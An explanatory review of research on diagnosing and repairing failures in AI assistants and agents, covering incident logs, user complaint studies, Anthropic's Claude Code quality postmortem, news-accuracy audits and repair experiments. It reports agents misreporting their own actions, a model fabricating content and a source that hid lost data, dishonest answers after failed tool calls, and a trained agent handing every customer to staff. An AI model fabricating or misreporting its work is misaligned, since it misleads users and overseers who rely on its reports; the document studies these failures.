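| An old system alert left in the chat history | Instructions to give a scheduling program access to the whole disk, in reply to an unrelated question | The model |
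| Nothing, because the request failed | Leftover headings sent as a weekly review, with a record crediting a model | A script |
| A genuine list of research papers, with no label saying where it came from | News that the user's project had released a new version, with an invented source | The model |

No model wrote the false content in the weekly review, so that incident can't show that a model behaved as trained. The list of papers was accurate, and the missing label doesn't explain why the model invented a source. The error messages and the old alert are therefore better evidence for Wu's view.

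A model can behave as trained and still be at fault. The stored text given to Wu's model contained "HTTP Error 400", which was enough for a careful reader to conclude that the notes were missing. In Sethi and colleagues' experiments, a model almost always reported the failure when a tool returned an explicit error, but that model had called the tool itself and needed one value from it. Wu's model received the errors as material to interpret, with a prompt to find connections, so it had less reason to report a fault.

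The incident is easier to understand as two faults, like the shop's skipped lookup and its false claim to have checked. The system lost the notes, and the model then made up content, which hid the loss. If the model had noticed the errors, it could have told the user that the digest had failed, but it still couldn't have written it. Repairing the logging would have prevented this incident, while a more careful model might also have noticed the next failure.

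Wu could measure how much the model contributed to the failure by replaying the second request with the stored errors on several models, with and without an instruction to report unusable input. The paper reports no such test. The closest evidence is that certain unsupported claims in the affected job fell by 53% to 92% after Wu added safeguards, including instructions against fabrication. This suggests that the model's behaviour could be corrected, although the claims Wu counted were mostly speculative chains of cause and effect rather than invented events.

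All of this evidence comes from one system over eight weeks. Wu sorted the incidents with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and nobody independent labelled them. Claude also helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. Wu has an interest in the conclusion too, having published part of the system's defences as a software package. However, Wu is blaming software that Wu designed, and has made all 22 incident reports public, so others could reclassify them. The data exclude failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest time a failure goes undetected may be more than 60 days.

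### What users report and what they can't see

Wu could open every log, but someone who delegates work to a commercial agent usually has only the agent's own report and perhaps a long, tedious trace. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what such people complain about. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts that described an agent mishandling a task, and to sort the 6,623 complaints in them into 23 categories.

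In 679 complaints (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One agent said it had changed 15 files, but the user later found that one was unchanged. Only three kinds of complaint were more common: agents running without making progress (15.4%), breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from an agreed plan (11.5%).

The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. People choose what to post, and most of the larger communities were about coding. Nearly half of the posts with complaints came from one community devoted to Claude. Mittal and colleagues also left out service outages and cases where the agent couldn't solve the problem, which raises the share of every remaining category.

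The model that sorted the posts was usually right when it assigned a category (95% precision), but it found only 66% of the failures that human annotators identified. The share it found across the whole collection may be lower, because the researchers picked most of the 95 test posts from those the model had already flagged, which left few chances to find posts it had missed altogether.

Users who believe a system's false report see no reason to complain about it. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to read short descriptions of failures and rate them. Participants tended to rate categories as more severe when they thought them harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and they rated misreported actions as both severe and hard to notice. How often a category appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03), although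 only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

Unprompted recall also misses many of these failures. Before reading the descriptions, only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific failure of this kind, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. Once they had read the descriptions, each category was recognised from experience by at least one participant.

The complaints show what disappointed users, but rarely why it happened. When a user writes that an agent ignored an instruction, the instruction may have been ambiguous, or the harness may have dropped it before the model's next turn. Usually, neither the user nor the model that sorted the posts could check. A smaller concern is that most of the researchers work at Microsoft, whose coding agent was the subject of one of the eight communities.

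The share of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions. That is plausible, but the share would also fall if users complained more about other things, and complaints about wasted time and resources made up a growing share.

### When the company names the cause

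In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the company's models.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower default setting for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Complaints after the change, and slightly lower scores in earlier internal tests |
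| A bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | A fault in the code that matched the symptoms |
| An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The evidence is strongest for the length instruction. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and compared the results, as an engineer would to test the shop's bad instruction. The length instruction affected the newest model, Opus 4.7, and two older ones, so blaming the newest model would have been wrong. The discarded reasoning resembles a retrieval failure because useful text existed but didn't reach the model. The lower reasoning setting doesn't fit any of the shop's five causes. Anthropic knowingly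 traded some quality for speed and later decided this was a mistake.

The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug. Many of its staff were using a different version of the software, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Its usual tests also missed the harm from the length instruction, which engineers found only when they ran a broader set of tests.

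Anthropic assigned these causes itself, using code and records that outsiders can't inspect. It also sells other companies access to its models through a service it says was unaffected, and a fault confined to Claude Code is less damaging to that business than a fault in the models would be. But Anthropic admitted three mistakes and published their dates and the wording of the instruction, which gives outsiders something to check.

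Some outside evidence comes from an audit by Stella Laurenzo, reported by the trade publication InfoQ (2026), of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ judged that these symptoms closely matched Anthropic's account, although the account doesn't confirm everything in the audit.

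The match supports the users' complaint more than it supports Anthropic's explanation, because a weaker model, a lower reasoning setting and lost reasoning could all make an agent edit before it has read enough. The developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame. He is probably right, but his conclusion relies on Anthropic's account.

People with dated session files could test the explanation further. None of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, so users who had installed the fixes should have seen an improvement that week. If their results stayed just as poor, there was probably another cause. Anthropic could run a stronger test by replaying failed sessions with each change reversed. Its account does not include an estimate of how much of the decline each change caused.

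### Judging news answers from the outside

Outside auditors of public chatbots don't have the code or logs, and often work only from answers and their attached links. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in 2025. For this study, journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025.

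The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources affected 31%, inaccuracies 20% and missing context 14%, and some answers had more than one of these. More than half of the answers with a significant problem therefore had no significant inaccuracy. Sourcing explains most of the difference between products. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and each of the other three in 24% or fewer, but all four had significant inaccuracies in 18% to 22%.

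The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common kinds of inaccuracy but doesn't count it separately. Its companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), has separate categories for fabricated facts, misread sources, outdated statements and outdated sources.

- ChatGPT said in May 2025 that Francis was the pope. Francis had died in April, and a page that ChatGPT cited gave the correct information.
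- Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It was accurately citing a news story from 2023, and Sweden had joined in 2024.

Replacing the old page might have corrected Copilot's answer but not ChatGPT's, where the old fact more likely came from training. Neither diagnosis is certain, because a link doesn't prove that the model received the text of the page. To confirm them, an engineer would need to see the model's input or ask again with a current page supplied.

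The journalists rated how the assistants handled reporting from the journalists' own employers, and the study's foreword includes calls for regulators to act and for AI companies to give publishers more control over their content. This potential bias matters less for facts anyone can check, such as who the pope was, than for whether a source adequately supports a claim, which leaves more room for judgement.

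Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a similar audit that scores timeliness separately from factual accuracy. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Daily repetition could also help an engineer diagnose failures by showing whether an answer changed soon after an official page did, or kept changing while the page stayed the same.

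### An audit that assigns causes

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) assigned a cause to every chatbot error. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC News reports in six languages. The chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly on average and made 1,497 errors. Three language models sorted the errors into eight types.

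| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient page | 38.8% |
| Found a page on the same subject with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave an answer in a form that the grader couldn't read | 9.2% |
| Overrode the page with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right page | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
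| Dropped a qualification, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Suzgun and colleagues add the first two rows and conclude that retrieval caused over 70% of the errors. But some answers in the second row may not have been wrong. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but an English-language industry site gave 10–12%. According to the researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a chatbot using that site answered 10%. Unless the question specified the BBC's figure, the question was at least partly at fault.

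The same example helps to explain why every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. They could read Hindi, but their searches often led them to English pages with different details.

The eight types also tend to miss fabrication. If a chatbot found nothing and picked an option anyway, the error would normally count as a failed search, even though the chatbot had also presented a guess as an answer. Staleness may be undercounted too, because an old article on the right subject could fall under "different details", and because the questions gave the current date, which ordinary users rarely do.

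The three models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them. These models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose chatbots were among those tested. The researchers are mostly at Stanford University, and two also list Together AI, which sells access to AI models. They acknowledge that their error types don't cleanly separate the search from the model, because the model writes the search queries and chooses among the results.

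Suzgun and colleagues also turned web search off, which lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. This shows that the chatbots relied on search to answer correctly, but not that search caused any particular error.

Even when the search did miss the right article, better search software may not fix the problem. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its articles without permission. A chatbot could still get full marks by finding the same fact elsewhere, but some details may have appeared only in the BBC's report. If the search missed such a report because the company respected the BBC's restrictions, the company would need a licence to correct the answer, and improving the ranking of search results would not help.

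## What happens when the repair targets the wrong cause

If the shop tunes its search in response to a complaint about last year's sale page, the assistant will keep saying 30 days. That repair only wastes time, but other misdirected repairs break answers that were right. Several 2026 studies measured the effects of repairs, though only a few deliberately applied the wrong one.

### Matched and mismatched repairs

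*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of mismatched repairs. It uses three sets of tasks, each with a different usual fault. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents try actions that the situation doesn't allow. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, they don't know the right procedure. In a set of questions about financial data, they may find the evidence but break a strict format. For each set, the researchers tried a repair for its usual fault, a repair meant for a different fault, and generic advice.

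| Tasks | No repair | Matched repair | Generic repair | Mismatched repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40.1% | 91.9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| AppWorld | Not comparable | 70.2% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Financial data | 38.0% | 94.5% | 80.5% | 37.8% |

The matched repair did better than the mismatched one every time, but the mismatched repair was mostly useless rather than harmful. It left accuracy unchanged on the financial questions, and agents in ALFWorld still did better with it than with no repair. Wang and colleagues write that mismatched repairs conflicted with what the agents needed in these two settings. The scores don't support that, because neither setting's score was noticeably lower than with no repair.

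The benefit of a correct diagnosis is also hard to separate from the quality of the repair. In ALFWorld, the matched repair included software that ranked the permitted actions by hand-written rules and showed the agent only the top 12. On one half of the tasks, an agent given the diagnosis without the ranking succeeded 38.8% of the time, about as often as with no repair. When an agent given the generic advice was shown 12 permitted actions chosen at random, its success rate fell from 54.5% to 25.4%.

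Some generic repairs made systems much worse. MIPROv2, which automatically tunes a prompt's instructions and examples, cut Qwen3.5-27B's success on AppWorld's standard tasks from 42.3% to 4.8%, though it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 23.2% to 57.1%.

Wang and colleagues made one diagnosis for each set of tasks, whereas *Doctor-RAG* diagnoses each failed search-and-answer run separately. It then rewrites the answer's format, redoes the reasoning, rewords the query or plans a new search. It repaired 22.1% of failures after a correct diagnosis and 10.5% after a wrong one. The gap was largest for format errors (41.3% versus 11.1%) and smallest for retrieval errors (17.7% versus 12.2%), probably because many of them still got a new search when misdiagnosed.

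Plain reruns of the same failures succeeded 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the system and model, so a wrong diagnosis was about as good as no diagnosis. The comparison may exaggerate the value of a correct diagnosis, because failures that are hard to diagnose may also be hard to repair. The reference diagnoses also came from another model rather than people. In a cleaner comparison, the same study applied one generic repair to every failure, which lowered the gain in correct answers by up to 11 percentage points.

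The penalty for a wrong diagnosis can be smaller. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) tested a spoken dialogue system that asks the speaker to clarify words it may have misheard. On one large set of noisy recordings, the system's word error rate fell by about 11 points when it had correctly identified the cause of the error, such as background noise, and by about 6 points when it had not. There was no improvement when the system missed the error altogether. Almost any clarifying question gets the speaker to repeat the words, which may be why asking helped even after a wrong diagnosis.

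A wrong diagnosis seems to do more damage once it has shaped a plan. *Poison Valleys* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a misconception in a coding model's hypothesis about a bug, in its plan for the repair, or in both. The model failed about 30% more often when the misconception was in the plan than when it was only in the hypothesis. The experiment used only two artificial tasks, but it suggests that an engineer should check a diagnosis before asking an agent to plan around it.

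### When the diagnosis is right and the repair is wrong

*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) studied a customer-service agent for a simulated retailer. The agent has four modules, each a separate call to a language model. One rewrites the customer's request, one plans, one (the router) chooses which tool to call, and one writes the reply. To find which module contributed most to the failures, Yoon and Kim replaced each module's output with a better one from a stronger model and let the rest continue. Replacing the router's output reduced failures the most.

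They then tried an ordinary repair, adding five examples of corrected mistakes to a module's prompt. A judge model scored how badly the agent failed. The table shows the change in that score, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Agent's model | Examples added to the router | Examples added to the request rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

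Repairing the router made two of the three agents worse. For those two, the difference between repairing the router and repairing the request rewriter was statistically significant, but the improvement from repairing the rewriter was not itself significant for any agent. For scale, the gpt-4o-mini agent averaged 1.87 when it chose the right first action and 4.69 when it didn't.

The router was still the right diagnosis, since supplying the correct action in place of its choice improved the gpt-4o-mini agent's score by 2.01. Rewriting the router's instructions or upgrading its model had almost no effect, so the harm came from the added examples.

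Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, so correcting the router disrupted them. This is hard to assess with only three agents, and it isn't obvious how separate calls to a general-purpose model would have adapted to each other. A simpler possibility is that the examples, which came from the most severe failures, biased the router towards the tools they mentioned. For the Qwen agent, the researchers reused examples of gpt-4o-mini's mistakes rather than its own. Adding five randomly chosen examples of correct decisions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

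### What training on one kind of error does to the others

Changing a prompt is easy to undo. Retraining a model is not, and it can affect answers that have nothing to do with the original fault. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a benchmark of 9,448 items that tests four kinds of error separately:

- **Missing knowledge:** the model never learned the fact. Some items concern invented entities or news from after the model's training.
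- **Wrong knowledge:** what the model learned is incorrect or outdated.
- **Reasoning:** the model has the facts but combines them wrongly.
- **Instruction following:** the output breaks a stated constraint.

Researchers ran the test on 24 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error rate (13.9%). They then tried common repairs on Llama-3.1-8B. The reasoning version had further training on worked answers to school mathematics problems.

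| Kind of error | Original model, one example in the prompt | Three examples | Instruction-tuned version | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Wrong knowledge | 43.2% | 43.0% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Instruction following | 35.3% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 61.9% |

Training on reasoning reduced mathematical errors by about 6 points but increased each of the other kinds by 18 to 27 points. A team that mistook a stale fact for poor reasoning and used this repair would probably have ended up with a worse model.

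The size of the damage may not carry over to other models, because Wu and colleagues tested one small model and one narrow training set. A broader mixture of training data might have avoided much of the harm. Some of the new errors may also not reflect lost knowledge, since a model trained to write out mathematical solutions might still know a fact but answer in a form that the grader rejects. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. The instruction-tuned version made wrong-knowledge errors 38.6% of the time in this experiment but 25.5% in the comparison of 24 models.

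The results are weak evidence about staleness because the benchmark counts outdated claims together with claims that were never true. A newer model might correct the outdated claims but could still repeat a false belief that is common on the web.

Using a larger model had different effects. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, missing-knowledge errors fell from 18.4% to 7.4% and instruction errors from 32.5% to 15.8%. Wrong-knowledge errors fell only from 23.2% to 20.7%, perhaps partly because both models learned from similar text, including its mistakes.

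### Assigning the cause before training

The food-delivery service Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan, tries to avoid training its model on faults that lie elsewhere. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how it replaced GPT-5.4 in its customer-service agent with its own model, CARE-31B. The agent handles refunds, missing items and late orders in seven regions. Failures from each version of the model supply the training data for the next, but only after the following steps:

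1. An outside model looks for suspicious conversations and analyses them. A separate reviewer then confirms or rejects each suspected failure. Neither sees which model served the customer.
2. For each confirmed failure, the system collects the full conversation, the tool results, and the procedure, prompt and tool definitions in force at the time, along with any recent changes to them.
3. Where feasible, it replays the conversation while varying one thing at a time: the model, the written procedure and prompt, or the tools and harness.
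4. It assigns a cause. If it can't isolate one, it records several causes or "unknown".

| Cause | Evidence sought | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same wrong decision recurs with the same input and working tools | Train on a corrected version of that decision |
| Written procedure or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite it |
| Tools, harness or routing | Calls or results don't match the expected format or route | Repair the software |
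| Inspection | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Recalibrate the judge and discard the verdict |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Restore the service and record no verdict on quality |

Jiang and colleagues separate the causes of failure because a model trained on tool failures could learn to work around a broken tool. If the tool failed first, they send the case to tool repair, even if the model also made a mistake later. This keeps tool failures out of the training data, but it may also leave out an important kind of error. A model that invents a balance after receiving garbled text has made its own mistake, and under this rule it would not learn from it.

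Two refund conversations show how difficult the judgement can be. In one, a frustrated customer asked about a cancelled order, and the agent showed a card for an order from a different merchant without giving a refund status. The reviewers eventually judged this correct because the tool that identifies the order had returned nothing, and the procedure then allowed the agent only to ask the customer to pick an order.

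In the other case, the customer said the order was from Merchant A, but the agent looked up an order from Merchant B that had arrived three days earlier. After the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but showed the Merchant B order again. The reviewers confirmed this as a failure. The tool for identifying the order had returned the Merchant B order three times, so the fault lay partly in the tool and perhaps partly in the model, which should have stopped using that order after the correction. Training the model would not fix the tool, and if only the tool were repaired, the model might still ignore corrections. The paper does not give the final attribution for this case or the number of failures assigned to each cause.

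Over five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, or from about 36 to 11 of 559 test cases. GPT-5.4's rate was 4.60%. Customer satisfaction with CARE-31B started 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's and rose to roughly match it.

No comparison isolates the effect of attribution. Engineers were also changing the harness between versions, which may account for some of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the attributions were right. They also chose the final version from four candidates using the same 559 cases, which probably makes 1.97% a little optimistic. To measure what attribution adds, they could train a second copy of the model on every confirmed failure, whatever its cause, and compare the two.

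The training methods being compared all used the same 280 corrected decisions, each of which had passed the attribution step. The adopted method trains the model on its own outputs, guided by a copy of itself that can see the diagnosis and the correction. Training the model only to imitate the corrections made it emit tool calls without stopping. Training it to prefer each correction over the original mistake made it hand customers to human staff immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Yet its rate of confirmed failures was 1.88%, lower than that of the version Keeta released, so a team judging by that rate alone would have chosen it. The rate was low because an agent that hands over at once makes few decisions that can be wrong.

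### Which repairs help with which causes

The table pairs each of the shop's five causes with seven common repairs. "Untested" means that nobody seems to have measured that pair, so the repair may still work.

| Cause | Repair | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabrication** | Stricter grounding orders | Helps | Kaynar and colleagues: an order never to fabricate cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when agents were denied a file |
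| | Larger model | Helps | Wu and colleagues: missing-knowledge errors were 18.4% for the smaller Llama 3 and 7.4% for the larger |
| | Longer prompt | No gain | Wu and colleagues: two more examples changed missing-knowledge errors by 0.2 points |
| | More training | Harms | Wu and colleagues: missing-knowledge errors rose from 12.0% to 29.6% |
| | More retrieval | May harm | Leung and colleagues: fabricated answers rose from 34 to 53, though some may be relabelled retrieval errors |
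| | Refreshed index, forced tool call | Untested | |
| **Retrieval failure** | More retrieval | Helps | *When Knowledge Changes* (2026): repaired 32.5% of faults on the retrieval side |
| | Stricter grounding orders | Mixed | *In RAG We Trust?*: a model given off-topic passages never answered wrongly, but declined questions it could mostly answer unaided |
| | Larger model, more training, longer prompt, refreshed index, forced tool call | Untested | |
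| **Staleness** | Refreshed index | Helps, indirectly | Ahmed and colleagues: a current document corrected 97% to 100% of wrong answers |
| | Longer prompt | Helps | Ahmed and colleagues: stating when a document expired let large models stop using it |
| | Larger model | No clear gain | Ahmed and colleagues: one old document still overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct answers |
| | Stricter grounding orders | Harms | Ahmed and colleagues: an order to follow the document raised overturned answers from 30% to 66% |
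| | More retrieval | Harms if the extra pages are old | Hu and colleagues: accuracy fell by 6.3 points |
| | More training | May harm | Wu and colleagues: errors from wrong or outdated knowledge rose from 43.2% to 67.0% |
| | Forced tool call | Untested | |
| **Specification failure** | Longer prompt | Helps | Onagh and Nayebi: a full template for requirements cut failed tests by 47% |
| | Stricter grounding orders | Helps in one case | Li and colleagues: an order to use only the given text halved GPT-4o's unwanted corrections in summaries |
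| | More retrieval, larger model, more training, refreshed index, forced tool call | Untested | |
| **Missing execution step** | Forced tool call | Helps, indirectly | *Retrieved but Not Read*: a model made 14 errors in 50 when it could skip opening a page, and none when it had the page already |
| | Longer prompt | Helps the report, not the step | Sethi and colleagues: requiring a status line cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% |
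| | Larger model | No gain | Yoon and Kim: upgrading the module that chose the tools changed almost nothing |
| | Stricter grounding orders | Harms | Sethi and colleagues: dishonest answers after a failed tool call rose from 10.2% to 14.1% |
| | More retrieval, more training, refreshed index | Untested | |

The diagnosis matters most clearly when the repair is an instruction to follow the supplied text. If the shop mistakes history (c) for history (a) and gives its assistant that instruction, it will make the stale answer harder to correct.

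Even a repair aimed at the right part of the system often leaves most of the faults unfixed. *When Knowledge Changes* examined RAG systems whose documents had changed. The share of retrieval faults repaired was 32.5% whether the system retrieved three chunks or five. A stronger generator repaired 32.6% of the faults that arose after retrieval. All the repairs together fixed 43.1% of the faults, but only 10.2% on one of the five datasets. An engineer who sees little improvement therefore can't conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

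Longer prompts help with specification failures only up to a point, because models follow each requirement less reliably as the number of requirements grows. Many of the other entries are based on a single study, and some on a single model. The evidence for refreshing an index comes from giving models a current document, not from repairing a real collection.

The shop could fill in the table for its own assistant. It would plant each of the five faults in a test copy, apply each of the seven repairs, and ask the same question 20 times for every pair. That comes to 700 runs, plus 100 with the faults left unrepaired. It should also repeat questions that the assistant already answers correctly, to check whether a repair makes those answers worse.
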